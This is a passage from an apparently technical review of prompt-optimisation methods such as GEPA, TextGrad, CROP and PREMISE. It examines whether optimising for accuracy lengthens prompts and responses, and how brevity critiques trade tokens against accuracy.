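EvoPromptGA has a model merge two existing prompts and rephrase the result. OPRO gives a model earlier prompts with their scores and a few examples of the task, and has it write new prompts. Neither method includes a critique of the target model's mistakes. Both improved accuracy by about four or five points while changing prompt length by only a few words. With the other target models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, the prompts from these two methods averaged between 29 and 37 words.

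Both methods score prompts only on accuracy, so optimising for accuracy alone doesn't have to make prompts much longer. This supports the view that the growth comes mainly from the drafts.

PromptWizard uses critiques, and its prompts were 23 times as long as the starting ones, but some of the added length may come from the worked examples it also includes. Its low accuracy with Llama is weak evidence that long prompts do harm. Llama scored 23% on a news task with four categories and 50% on a task with two options, with almost no variation between runs. These scores are close to chance, which suggests a more basic failure, such as answers in the wrong format. With Qwen2.5 32B, PromptWizard's prompts for the same two-option task averaged 337 words, and accuracy was 98%.

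CAPO's prompts were fairly long mainly because of worked examples, which made up about two thirds of the text across all models and tasks. When Zehle and colleagues removed the examples in a test on two tasks, the prompts still averaged 74 and 94 words, roughly three times as long as EvoPromptGA's. CAPO deducts points for length and doesn't use critiques of the target model's answers, so prompts can grow without such critiques. The researchers traced the extra text to CAPO's request to merge two prompts, which sometimes led the model to join them end to end and repeat material.

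The wording of the optimiser's instructions may also affect prompt length. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) asks one of its optimisers to explore creative changes, and suggests additions such as worked examples, checklists and rules for edge cases. RPT's instruction to merge and delete is almost the opposite, yet its prompts still grew, so asking for deletions isn't enough to prevent growth.

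### GEPA's claim of short prompts

Agrawal and colleagues present compact prompts as one of GEPA's strengths. They found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which included up to four worked examples for each part of a system. Worked examples can be very long, particularly when they contain whole passages for the model to read, so replacing them with instructions can make a prompt much shorter.

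The average saving is less certain because the paper is inconsistent. Its text describes GEPA's prompts as around 33% shorter than MIPROv2's, which would make them about two thirds of the length, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes them as less than 33% of the size.

In either case, the comparison is with another optimiser's prompts. GEPA's prompts are still much longer than the ones it started with. For one step of a HotpotQA system, the starting prompt was a nine-word request to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA replaced it with more than 500 words on how to find the missing information. The claim that GEPA's prompts are short is therefore compatible with the complaint that they become bloated.

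Liu and colleagues' data seem to contradict the claim more directly, since MIPROv2's prompts averaged 645 characters in their experiment and GEPA's 1,878. However, their counts appear to leave out worked examples. BootstrapFewShot adds worked examples to a prompt, yet they list its average length as 195 characters, less than the starting prompts' 214. If the counts cover only instructions, they can't show which optimiser's complete prompts cost more to send.

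Agrawal and colleagues also observe that better-performing optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts. This doesn't show that brevity improved performance, because the prompts differed in content as well as length. MIPROv2's were mostly examples, while GEPA's were mostly instructions.

### Does the added text help?

Longer prompts may make small models less accurate. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell as prompts lengthened, with a marked drop beyond 500 tokens. When extra text lowers accuracy, an optimiser that selects for accuracy should tend to reject the longer drafts.

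Tracking a prompt's length and accuracy can show when further growth stops improving accuracy, but not which instructions help or harm it. If accuracy stays level while a prompt doubles in length, the additions had no net benefit on the questions tested. Some additions may have raised accuracy while others lowered it, and part of the earlier text may have been useless too. A rule may also matter only for rare questions that a small test set doesn't include.

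Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to find out which additions were useful. They used GPT-4.1 to split each rewrite into individual edits, grouped similar edits, and measured how training scores changed after each kind. On HotpotQA, the largest gains followed edits about connecting facts across passages, checking answers before giving them, matching the level of detail requested and judging confidence. On Formula, the clearest gains followed rules about units and number formats, while scores changed little or fell after some specialised financial rules.

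Fatahi Bayat and colleagues treat these patterns as associations. One rewrite can contain several edits, so a useless rule may appear to cause a gain that another rule produced. An optimiser may also add specialised rules when only the hardest errors remain, which would make those rules look less useful than they are. A more direct test is to delete parts of a finished prompt and measure accuracy again, as Melcer and colleagues did with their 80-line prompt.

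## Whether accuracy-only optimisation lengthens responses

Accuracy-only optimisation makes responses longer in some experiments and shorter in others. Response length seems to depend more on what the new prompt instructs the target model to write than on the length of the prompt itself. Researchers often don't report response lengths under the starting prompt, so much of the evidence is indirect.

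### Responses before and after optimisation

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, comes closest to testing this directly. In one of its tasks, HotpotQA, the starting prompt told the target model to output only a JSON object. The researchers ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each and examined the responses to 450 test items, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

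| Prompt | Responses with reasoning before the JSON | 90th percentile of response length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 2.7% | 85 tokens |
| TextGrad | 25.7% | 235 tokens |
| GEPA | 38.9% | 303 tokens |
| MIPROv2 | 62.2% | 355 tokens |

All three optimisers found prompts that made the model write out its reasoning more often, even though the prompts still told it to output only JSON. The new prompts also scored higher on the task. This is good evidence that accuracy-only optimisation can lengthen responses, at least when the model starts out writing almost no reasoning.

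The typical response probably grew less than the 90th percentile suggests. Under the starting prompt, fewer than 3% of responses contained reasoning, so the response at the 90th percentile was very likely a bare JSON object. Under TextGrad's prompts, about a quarter contained reasoning, which is enough to move the 90th percentile into that group, though the median response may have grown very little.

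MIPROv2 lengthened responses the most, and it doesn't use critiques of the target model's mistakes, so responses can lengthen without such critiques. If writing out the steps helps a model link facts from several passages, selecting prompts by accuracy will favour those that get the model to do so, whether the prompts are long or short. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not test the effect of reasoning on its own.

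### TextGrad against plain chain of thought

Most of Shah and colleagues' own results with TextGrad are evidence against their claim that accuracy-only optimisation leads to overly verbose reasoning. They compared TextGrad with a plain chain-of-thought prompt, which adds "Think step by step" to the task description. The table gives average response length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Target model and task | Chain of thought | TextGrad | Change in length |
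|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | 198.4 (95.3%) | 185.5 (95.5%) | −7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Object Counting | 101.2 (96.0%) | 24.5 (90.5%) | −76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LogiQA | 540.5 (65.2%) | 663.0 (66.4%) | +23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 123.4 (90.2%) | 101.2 (89.8%) | −18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Object Counting | 56.3 (92.1%) | 32.7 (88.8%) | −42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LogiQA | 287.0 (61.2%) | 212.3 (60.1%) | −26% |

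TextGrad's responses were shorter in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemini on LogiQA, where responses were 122 tokens longer and accuracy was 1.2 points higher. On Object Counting, TextGrad's responses were much shorter, but its accuracy was lower than chain of thought's, by 5.5 points with Gemini and 3.3 points with Qwen. Optimising only for accuracy can therefore produce a prompt that gives shorter and less accurate responses than a four-word instruction does.

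These figures cannot show whether responses grew during optimisation, because TextGrad did not start from the chain-of-thought prompt. Its starting prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and Shah and colleagues do not report how long the responses to them were. If Gemini's responses on GSM8K averaged 150 tokens under the starting prompt, for example, TextGrad would have lengthened them by 24%, though they would still be shorter than chain-of-thought responses. If they averaged 220 tokens, it would have shortened them by 16%. The table is only evidence against TextGrad usually producing longer responses than ordinary chain of thought.

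### What the learned prompts ask for

The prompts that TextGrad learned help explain the differences between tasks. The five-step LogiQA prompt, about 360 words long, requires the model to analyse every option by its number, explain how each one meets or fails the criteria, and then compare the best option with the runners-up. With four options, a model that complies has to write four short analyses and a comparison. Plain chain of thought doesn't require this, and a model may stop once it has found a convincing answer.

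A short prompt can require a long response. "Explain why each option is right or wrong, then compare the best two" is 13 words long, but the response has to cover every option. The LogiQA result therefore isn't evidence that prompt length itself causes longer responses.

The GSM8K prompt has about 160 words, roughly six times as many as the starting prompt. Nearly half of them concern the final line of the response, such as the blank line before it, the single space after the colon and the absence of a dollar sign. Those rules lengthen the prompt but hardly affect response length. The other instructions include checking steps, which call for more text, but also a request to be concise. With Gemini, responses were slightly shorter than with chain-of-thought prompting.

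For Object Counting, TextGrad roughly doubled the prompt, from 23 words to about 50. The new prompt includes an instruction to be brief but none to reason. Gemini's responses averaged 24.5 tokens, enough for a brief sum and the answer but not for a list of the items. That may be why accuracy was lower than with chain of thought.

Shah and colleagues print one learned prompt per task and do not state which target model it was for. If both models received the same LogiQA prompt, it made Gemini write more than chain-of-thought prompting did and Qwen write less, so nobody could predict from the prompt alone whether it would lengthen or shorten responses. If Qwen had its own prompt, it may have written less because that prompt was less demanding.

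### Accidental pressure to be brief

Several features of an optimisation run can favour shorter responses even though nobody intended to reward brevity. For example, misplaced text can confuse the program that extracts the answer.

Ding and colleagues print some extreme critiques from their work on algebra problems. In one, the evaluator criticised the target model for writing "The number of vertical asymptotes is 1" just before giving the same answer in the required box. It treated the sentence as evidence that the prompt's rules against extra text had failed.

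Another critique concerned a prompt that went further and forbade the model to show its work. The model output only a number, −1, when the correct answer was 1. The evaluator noted that the many formatting rules might be drawing attention away from the mathematics, but it recommended telling the model to check its work internally instead of letting it write out its calculations. That instruction was unlikely to replace written steps, because the target model, GPT-4o-mini, has no separate stage of hidden reasoning. In this case, accuracy feedback helped to preserve a prompt that ruled out visible reasoning.

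Limits on response length create a similar pressure to keep responses short. In Melcer and colleagues' *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, a tight limit cut off many of the responses to optimised prompts before they reached an answer. An optimiser that tested its drafts under the same limit would probably have rejected some of those prompts. The size of the limit can therefore affect whether an accuracy-only method appears to cause verbosity.

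A third source of pressure may be an odd phrase in the evaluator's instructions. The accuracy template that Shah and colleagues print describes the metric as "The runtime of string-based function that checks if the prediction is correct", and the evaluator is instructed to improve only that metric. The intended metric is presumably whether the answer is correct. Taken literally, however, the instruction is to make the check faster, and a program can search a short response faster than a long one.

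One of Ding and colleagues' critiques fits this literal reading closely. At the sixth iteration of a run with 100 examples per batch, the evaluator criticised the prompt for encouraging verbosity when the aim was to shorten the output "for faster string-based correctness checking". Speed has no bearing on whether an algebra answer is correct. These experiments also used TextGrad, so the evaluator may well have received the same wording, though this link is an inference that Ding and colleagues do not make. It could be tested by replacing "runtime" with "result" in the template and checking whether such critiques disappear.

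Earlier critiques in the same run had recommended more detail. The prompt described a section called "Thought Process" but broke off mid-sentence, and the model's responses were also incomplete. At the second iteration, the evaluator suggested finishing the sentence with a request for enough detail to show the work and reasoning. At the fourth, it called for the model to show every intermediate and final step. The complaint about verbosity came at the sixth.

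Ding and colleagues attribute the reversal to the large batch, which gives the evaluator many problems at once and leads to competing objectives. The batch size could explain why the advice changed, and the template's wording could explain why speed came up at all. Accuracy feedback in this run pushed response length both up and down, so the final length would depend partly on which version of the prompt the program kept.

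### The accuracy-only run in PREMISE

*PREMISE* (Yu, Yu and Wang, June 2025) appears to support the claim more directly. The paper optimised prompts for accuracy and brevity together, then removed the brevity objective to measure its effect. The accuracy-only version was slightly more accurate but used more input tokens and more reasoning tokens, matching Shah and colleagues' description of prompts and reasoning lengthening together.

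However, the comparison is between the accuracy-only version and PREMISE. A prompt optimised only for accuracy should produce longer responses than one also optimised for brevity, even if accuracy-only optimisation leaves the original response length unchanged. To show that it lengthens responses, Yu and colleagues would also need to compare the accuracy-only version with its starting prompt.

The paper's discussion of this result gives no token counts and doesn't identify the model or benchmark. Its main experiments covered three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP), and the models responded very differently to the same method. It is hard to judge how widely the accuracy-only result applies without knowing which model it comes from.

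### Longer prompts and response times

Liu and colleagues claim that shorter prompts lead to more concise reasoning. They did not count response tokens, but they recorded how many seconds Claude Sonnet 4.5 took per example. Comparing its times under the starting prompts and GEPA's prompts gives a rough check of the claim.

| Task | Growth in prompt length | Time, starting prompt | Time, GEPA's prompt | Change in time |
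|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 2.1 times | 1.97 s | 1.93 s | −2% |
| MMLU | 20 times | 1.16 s | 1.16 s | 0% |
| GSM8K | 6 times | 5.02 s | 5.02 s | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 32 times | 5.58 s | 5.67 s | +2% |
| ScoNe | 5.1 times | 6.67 s | 7.23 s | +8% |
| HoVer | 15 times | 7.11 s | 9.85 s | +39% |
| PUPA | 38 times | 9.66 s | 8.81 s | −9% |

GEPA made the average prompt nearly nine times as long, but the average time rose by only 7%. The prompts for PUPA and HotpotQA grew the most, yet the model became faster on PUPA and hardly slower on HotpotQA. If response length rose steadily with prompt length, time should track prompt growth much more closely.

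The evidence for the claim is stronger when the comparison is limited to GSM8K, HotpotQA, ScoNe and HoVer, where the model wrote out a chain of thought. GEPA's prompts increased the average time on these four tasks by 14%. About four fifths of that increase came from HoVer, so it may reflect something particular about GEPA's HoVer prompt. ESPO's prompts were shorter than GEPA's on every task but GSM8K, and they increased the average time across the four tasks by only 4%.

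Time in seconds is an imperfect substitute for token count because it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how many calls the system makes. The PUPA times are particularly hard to interpret. The PUPA starting prompt is an instruction to refuse, which should produce a very short response, yet it was the slowest of all the starting prompts. Some of that time was probably spent on something other than generating the response.

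The speed differences between ESPO and GEPA have the same problem. ESPO was faster on HotpotQA (5.35 seconds against 5.67) and HoVer (8.38 against 9.85), as Liu and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the two methods' prompts also differed in content, and clearer instructions may lead a model to write less. Token counts would at least show whether the responses were shorter.

### Instructions for coding agents

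More controlled evidence on added instructions comes from coding agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits software over many steps. Many software projects contain a context file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes the project and tells agents how to work on it. Researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without this file, although such files are not the output of accuracy-only optimisation.

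In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in popular Python projects. They also built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written context files, averaging 641 words. Context files written by a language model raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, without significantly changing the success rate.

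Part of the extra cost could come from sending the file as input, so the number of reasoning tokens is more informative. The researchers counted these tokens for two models.

| Context file and benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench Lite | +22% | +10% |
| Written by a model, new benchmark | +14% | +10% |
| Written by developers, new benchmark | +20% | +2% |

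The agents ran more tests and read more files when they had a context file, partly because they followed its instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest that additional requirements make a task harder, which leads these models to reason for longer. Their experiment does not separate the effects of extra difficulty and extra work.

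Sometimes the presence of a context file was enough to cause wasted work. GPT-5.1 mini issued several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, even though its text was already in the prompt.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the opposite result. With a context file, average output fell by 20%, from 5,745 tokens to 4,591, and the median fell by 17%. Average time per task also fell by 20%. The researchers think most of the token reduction came from a small number of runs with very high token use. A file that explains how to build or test a project could plausibly keep an agent from using thousands of tokens on failed attempts.

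In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent worked without a context file, with the full file in its prompt, or with a wiki it could consult when needed. For Codex with GPT-5.5, output tokens varied by no more than 3.8% between these conditions, and the average number of tool calls was 32 in all three.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently on one project, whose context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, the agent ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and the time fell by about 23%. This comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis, so it could be due to chance. In another project, context was associated with slower work. Still, the warning could plausibly save effort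 by leading the agent to run fewer slow tests, even though it made the prompt longer.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies may disagree about success rates because a task that is difficult for one agent can be easy for another. The studies may also disagree about token use because their files contained different instructions. An agent does more work when told to test thoroughly and less when warned that the test suite is slow. None of these comparisons varies a file's length while keeping its instructions the same, so they show the effect of added instructions rather than of length alone.

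### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and prompts may have less control over this reasoning than over the answer. *SEER* (2025) tested several models on two sets of programming problems, adding a system prompt that encouraged concise reasoning. Most models reasoned for less time, but the reductions were generally small and inconsistent. The main exception was gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning shrank by more than half on one set, possibly because this model has a built-in way to control reasoning length.

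Prompts can affect reasoning length even when a model responds weakly to a request for brevity. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 reasoned substantially more when a context file gave it additional instructions. Models may be better at carrying out an extra task than at following a general request to think less.

Yu and colleagues' results with o1 show that a long prompt can increase hidden reasoning even when it includes an instruction to be brief. On GSM8K, their optimised prompt increased the input from 68 to 519 tokens and the hidden reasoning from 249 to 1,012. Hidden reasoning also doubled on SVAMP and rose by 42% on MATH-500. Yu and colleagues suspect that o1's training favours elaborate self-reflection. Another possibility is that the model used tokens to work out how to comply with the prompt's many rules.

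With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, PREMISE's prompt increased the input on GSM8K from 74 to 650 tokens but reduced hidden reasoning from 1,023 tokens to 218. Lengthening the prompt for broadly the same purpose had quadrupled the other model's reasoning.

Counting only the visible text would have hidden this difference. On GSM8K, o1's visible response shrank by 69%, from 114 tokens to 35, but its total output, including hidden reasoning, rose from 363 tokens to 1,047.

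## Adding a written critique of length

CROP and PREMISE deliberately encourage brevity by giving the optimiser written criticism of response length as well as accuracy, whereas any pressure to be brief in the experiments described so far was accidental.

### One round of CROP

CROP has the same three roles as TextGrad, plus a second evaluator that deals only with length. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, each round has five steps:

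1. The target model answers a batch of questions under the current prompt.
2. The accuracy evaluator compares each response with the correct answer and writes a critique.
3. The brevity evaluator reads the prompt, the question and the response, and writes a second critique on how to shorten the response.
4. The program joins the two critiques end to end. It also scores the prompt on the batch's accuracy and average response length, and saves the prompt if no earlier one scored higher.
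5. The optimiser reads every question, response and critique in the batch and writes the next prompt.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both kinds of critique, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the prompts. With a batch of 128 questions, the size that Shah and colleagues recommend, one round takes up to 385 calls: 128 for responses, 256 for critiques and one for the rewrite.

The brevity evaluator is instructed to shorten the response "by only few words without hurting the quality", removing filler and keeping the reasoning. Shah and colleagues ask for small cuts because they expect a large one to make the optimiser discard logic that the target model needs. Small cuts can still add up over many rounds, and the evaluator receives only the current response, so it can't measure how much has already been removed.

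A length threshold is supposed to stop this. According to the paper's description, the program requests a brevity critique only when a response exceeds a set length. But Shah and colleagues don't state that length, and their pseudocode requests one for every response without checking its length. If the real program does the same, the pressure to be brief continues however short the responses become.

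The brevity evaluator also lacks the correct answer, so it may recommend trimming a wrong response that needed more steps. The optimiser then has to weigh that advice against the accuracy critique of the same response.

### The price of a token

The program chooses the best prompt by a score that rewards accuracy and deducts points for length:

S = accuracy − λ × (average response length ÷ average chain-of-thought length)

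Shah and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 on validation data and settled on 0.2. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the target model, the test results on GSM8K give these scores:

- Chain of thought: 0.953 − 0.2 × (198.4 ÷ 198.4) = 0.753
- TextGrad: 0.955 − 0.2 × (185.5 ÷ 198.4) = 0.768
- CROP: 0.934 − 0.2 × (50.0 ÷ 198.4) = 0.884

With λ = 0.2, a full chain-of-thought response lowers the score as much as losing 20 points of accuracy, so one point offsets 5% of that response's length. That is about 10 tokens per response on GSM8K, 5 on Object Counting and 27 on LogiQA. One point is one answer in a hundred, so on GSM8K the score stays the same if each extra wrong answer comes with a saving of 992 tokens. Those tokens cost about one cent at $10 per million output tokens, and many applications would lose more than that from a wrong answer.

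CROP did better than that minimum. Over 1,000 GSM8K questions, it would save 148,400 tokens and add 19 wrong answers, or about 7,800 tokens saved per extra error.

Shah and colleagues also tested a prompt that forbids reasoning. With the same λ, it beats CROP's prompt on LogiQA for both models by CROP's own score. With Gemini, it reached 60.4% accuracy using 5.1 tokens per response, which gives S = 0.602, while CROP's prompt reached 64.2% using 181 tokens, which gives 0.575. With Qwen2.5 7B the margin is small, 0.538 against 0.534. For CROP's prompt to score higher with Gemini, λ would have to be below about 0.12. On the other two tasks, prompts that allow reasoning score much higher, because forbidding it lowers Gemini's accuracy by 44 points on GSM8K and 30 on Object Counting compared with chain of thought.

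Chance also affects the choice of prompt. In the pseudocode, each prompt is scored on a single batch of training questions, and each round draws a new batch, so a prompt can win because its batch was easy. With 128 questions and a true accuracy of 94%, the standard error is about 2 points, which affects the score as much as a tenth of the chain-of-thought length. At LogiQA's accuracy of about 65%, the standard error is 4 points, equivalent to 114 tokens per response.

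### How much accuracy CROP lost

CROP cut response length by about two thirds or more in every comparison with chain of thought. The table gives average response length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Target model and task | Chain of thought | CROP | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | 198.4 (95.3%) | 50.0 (93.4%) | −74.8% | −1.9 points |
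| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Object Counting | 101.2 (96.0%) | 19.6 (94.8%) | −80.6% | −1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LogiQA | 540.5 (65.2%) | 181.0 (64.2%) | −66.5% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 123.4 (90.2%) | 21.3 (87.8%) | −82.7% | −2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Object Counting | 56.3 (92.1%) | 12.1 (90.1%) | −78.5% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LogiQA | 287.0 (61.2%) | 84.2 (59.3%) | −70.7% | −1.9 points |

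Accuracy fell in all six cases. In their list of contributions, Shah and colleagues describe CROP as "strictly preserving the task accuracy" of chain of thought, but in their abstract they mention a "nominal decline in performance", which fits the results better. If CROP had no effect on accuracy and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the probability of all six falling would be 1/64.

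The GSM8K result is precise enough to test separately. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 1,319 test problems. If Shah and colleagues used all of them, as their reference to official test splits suggests, and Gemini answered each one once, it got 1,257 right with chain of thought and 1,232 with CROP. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a standard error for the difference of √((0.953 × 0.047 + 0.934 × 0.066) ÷ 1,319), or 0.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 0.1 to 3.7 points.

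Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the true interval is probably narrower. Its lower end stays just above zero even in the extreme case where the two prompts never failed on the same question. The loss on GSM8K is therefore probably real, though it may be very small. The observed share of wrong answers rose from 4.7% to 6.6%, a relative increase of 40%.

Shah and colleagues say they chose λ = 0.2 because it saved the most tokens without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. But a real loss can easily fail to reach significance on a small validation set. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, a loss of four percentage points could go undetected. They don't give the size of their validation sets.

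On Object Counting, CROP's responses were shorter and more accurate than TextGrad's (94.8% against 90.5% with Gemini). TextGrad's prompt asked for brevity but not for any reasoning, whereas the CROP prompt in the paper's appendix asks for a calculation on a single line. In this case, the method with a brevity critique kept a useful step that the method with only accuracy feedback left out.

All three CROP prompts in the appendix grew during optimisation, from 27 words to 47 on GSM8K, from 23 to 74 on Object Counting and from 32 to 80 on LogiQA. Most of the new text restricts what the target model may write. The GSM8K prompt, for example, includes instructions to leave out labels and focus on "chained calculations". Shah and colleagues describe the model's switch to mathematical shorthand as spontaneous, but the model was following an instruction that the optimiser had written into the prompt.

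### When the reasoning disappears

A brevity critique can remove the calculation along with the filler. Shah and colleagues saw this on Object Counting when they changed the optimiser or the batch size. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the optimiser and a batch of 128, the final prompt included an instruction to provide only the answer, without explanation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a batch of one, it included an instruction to go straight to the answer. They report that the problem did not occur with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a batch of 128.

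The prompt Shah and colleagues print for this successful setting doesn't clearly support that conclusion. It bans filler, restatements of the question and full sentences, then ends "Simply provide the final sum." A model that followed it would show no more reasoning than it would under the two failed prompts. They print no accuracy or token counts for any of the three prompts, so the comparison depends on how one interprets the wording.

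The appendix contains a different prompt for the same task, the one that asks for a single-line calculation. The main results fit this version better. Gemini's responses averaged 19.6 tokens under CROP and 9.4 when it was forbidden to reason, and the difference is about enough for a short sum. But the appendix prompt introduces "a mathematical reasoning question", as the GSM8K starting prompt does, while the Object Counting starting prompt begins "Solve the problem". It also bans dollar signs, which are irrelevant to counting objects. The optimiser may have started from the GSM8K prompt in that run, or Shah and colleagues may have printed prompts from different runs. Either way, one prompt per setting is too little to establish that a strong optimiser and a large batch reliably preserve reasoning.

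The failure with a batch of one has two plausible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Shah and colleagues attribute it to unstable feedback, since a single response may mislead the optimiser. The other possible cause is that most one-question batches leave nothing real to criticise except length. If the target model is right 95% of the time, 95% of these batches contain no mistake, while a batch of 128 would contain no mistake only about once in 700 rounds.

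The other possible cause is the score. On a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the winning prompt is the one that gave the shortest correct response. Gemini gets 66.4% of Object Counting questions right without reasoning. A prompt that forbids reasoning has about a two-in-three chance of being right on its only question, and would then outscore every prompt that allows reasoning. Scoring prompts on a larger validation set, while still writing critiques for one question at a time, would show which cause matters more.

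Large batches have drawbacks too. When Ding and colleagues gave one evaluator call 100 examples, the critiques became long plans that mixed formatting, section definitions and constraints on evaluation. Each of CROP's evaluators receives one response, so only the optimiser has to reconcile material from the whole batch. That could be why Shah and colleagues needed a strong model as the optimiser.

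Training experiments show more clearly how a length penalty can harm reasoning, although they change the model's weights instead of its prompt. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which Llama 3.2 1B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. After 50 steps, its average GSM8K response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9%.

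The reward encouraged this behaviour because one point of accuracy offset only two tokens. The average reward on GSM8K therefore rose from 0.147 to 0.209 even though the model got worse at maths. CROP's score would have ranked the original model higher. With λ = 0.2 and the original 78.4 tokens as the reference length, the original model scores 0.339 and the shortened one 0.281. Whether a length penalty leads to collapse thus depends partly on how heavily it weighs each token against accuracy.

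It also depends on how much reasoning the model needs. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), another study of length penalties in training, accuracy collapsed once responses were shorter than the model needed. Its researchers believe a 7-billion-parameter model can lose 90% of its reasoning on GSM8K and still answer correctly because the problems are easy for it. The penalty shortened a smaller model's responses much less.

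Some reasoning can help even when a model tends to write too much. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which large models do worse than small ones. The large models scored 66.5% when told to be brief and 61.7% when told to give only the answer. The researchers selected problems where long answers seemed to do harm, so the best length may be greater on other problems.

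### Separate critiques and combined instructions

CROP uses one evaluator call for accuracy and another for length. Combining them would save a call but might make the advice vaguer. Darshan and Divekar (2026) tested this choice with other objectives in *When Gradients Collide*. Their target model rated news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, and they used a version of TextGrad to try to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts.

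Some runs used a separate call to critique each criterion, and others used a single call to write advice for all four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how closely each piece of advice focused on one criterion, on a scale up to 10. Separate calls averaged 9.0 and joint calls 3.7. The gap is partly due to the measure itself, since advice about four criteria can hardly focus on one. The researchers also limited each piece of advice to three paragraphs, which left a joint call less room for each criterion. Still, they report that joint calls tended to produce generic comments about writing quality.

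Separate critiques weren't enough to improve the ratings. The arrangement closest to CROP's uses a separate critique for each criterion and an optimiser that reads them all together. With Qwen3 models, the ratings' average correlation with the experts' never rose above the starting 0.289 when the program checked each rewrite on validation data. Without that check, it fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. With DeepSeek v4 models in every role, it rose from 0.390 to 0.429. Stronger models seem to handle several objectives better, which fits Shah and colleagues' experience, though this test changed the target model as well as the optimiser.

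Darshan and Divekar also found that good instructions can interfere with each other. They optimised instructions for four criteria separately, then put the best one for each into a single prompt. The average correlation was 0.220, below both the 0.305 from using each instruction separately and the 0.284 from a plain request to rate from 1 to 5. They suspect that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, because the fluency instruction had about 800 tokens and the relevance instruction about four. But the correlation for relevance rose from 0.208 with the plain request to 0.257 with the combined prompt, so length alone can't explain the interference.

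These results come from three runs per setting, and four rating criteria may behave differently from accuracy and brevity. The measurements of how closely optimisers follow advice are more directly relevant to CROP. Claude rated compliance between 7.8 and 8.8 out of 10 in every arrangement. An optimiser that compliant would probably also follow a brevity critique that removed necessary steps, so the result depends heavily on the content of the evaluator's critique.

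### How PREMISE defines wasted reasoning

PREMISE, which appeared in 2025, before CROP, starts from formal definitions of two faults. Overthinking means that the model writes more than it needs to reach a correct answer. If a correct response has L tokens and the shortest possible correct response has L*, the overthinking score is:

(L − L*) ÷ L

Yu and colleagues give an example about the profit from renovating a house. The model found the right answer, then tried several wrong interpretations before returning to it, using 1,568 tokens. With PREMISE's prompt, it used 152. If 152 were the minimum, the first response would score 0.90, meaning that 90% of its tokens were unnecessary.

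The true minimum is nearly impossible to find, because it would require searching every response the model might give. It may also be misleading, because a bare answer that happens to be right counts as a correct response. L* could then be just a few tokens, and nearly all useful reasoning would count as overthinking.

Underthinking applies to wrong responses and is meant to measure how early the reasoning went irretrievably wrong. Suppose a 200-token response could still have reached the right answer after 50 tokens but not after 51. The intended score appears to be 1 − 50/200 = 0.75, the share of the response written after those 50 tokens.

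The printed formula doesn't give this result because it uses the shortest opening from which the model could still reach the right answer, when it should use the longest. If the model could recover after 50 tokens, it could also recover after one token, so the formula gives 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. Nearly every long wrong response would score close to 1, wherever the mistake occurred.

This error may not have affected the optimisation, because the stated objective uses neither measure. It has two parts, whether the answer is wrong and how many tokens the response contains, and it looks for responses that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. Yu and colleagues combine the two textual gradients as follows:

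δ = λ δ_accuracy + (1 − λ) δ_length

Here a larger λ favours accuracy, the opposite of its effect in CROP. The formula borrows from numerical optimisation, where multiplying a gradient by 0.3 has an exact meaning. A written critique has no size to multiply, as Darshan and Divekar point out about textual gradients in general. λ could only stand for some difference in emphasis, and Yu and colleagues don't say how they expressed it or what value they used.

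The prompt that PREMISE produced is much harsher than CROP's. It includes a threat of "automatic failure" if the model exceeds its token limits, an instruction to skip explanations and use only equations, and formulas for common problem types. Its worked examples include the number of tokens each solution took.

### Where PREMISE saved tokens

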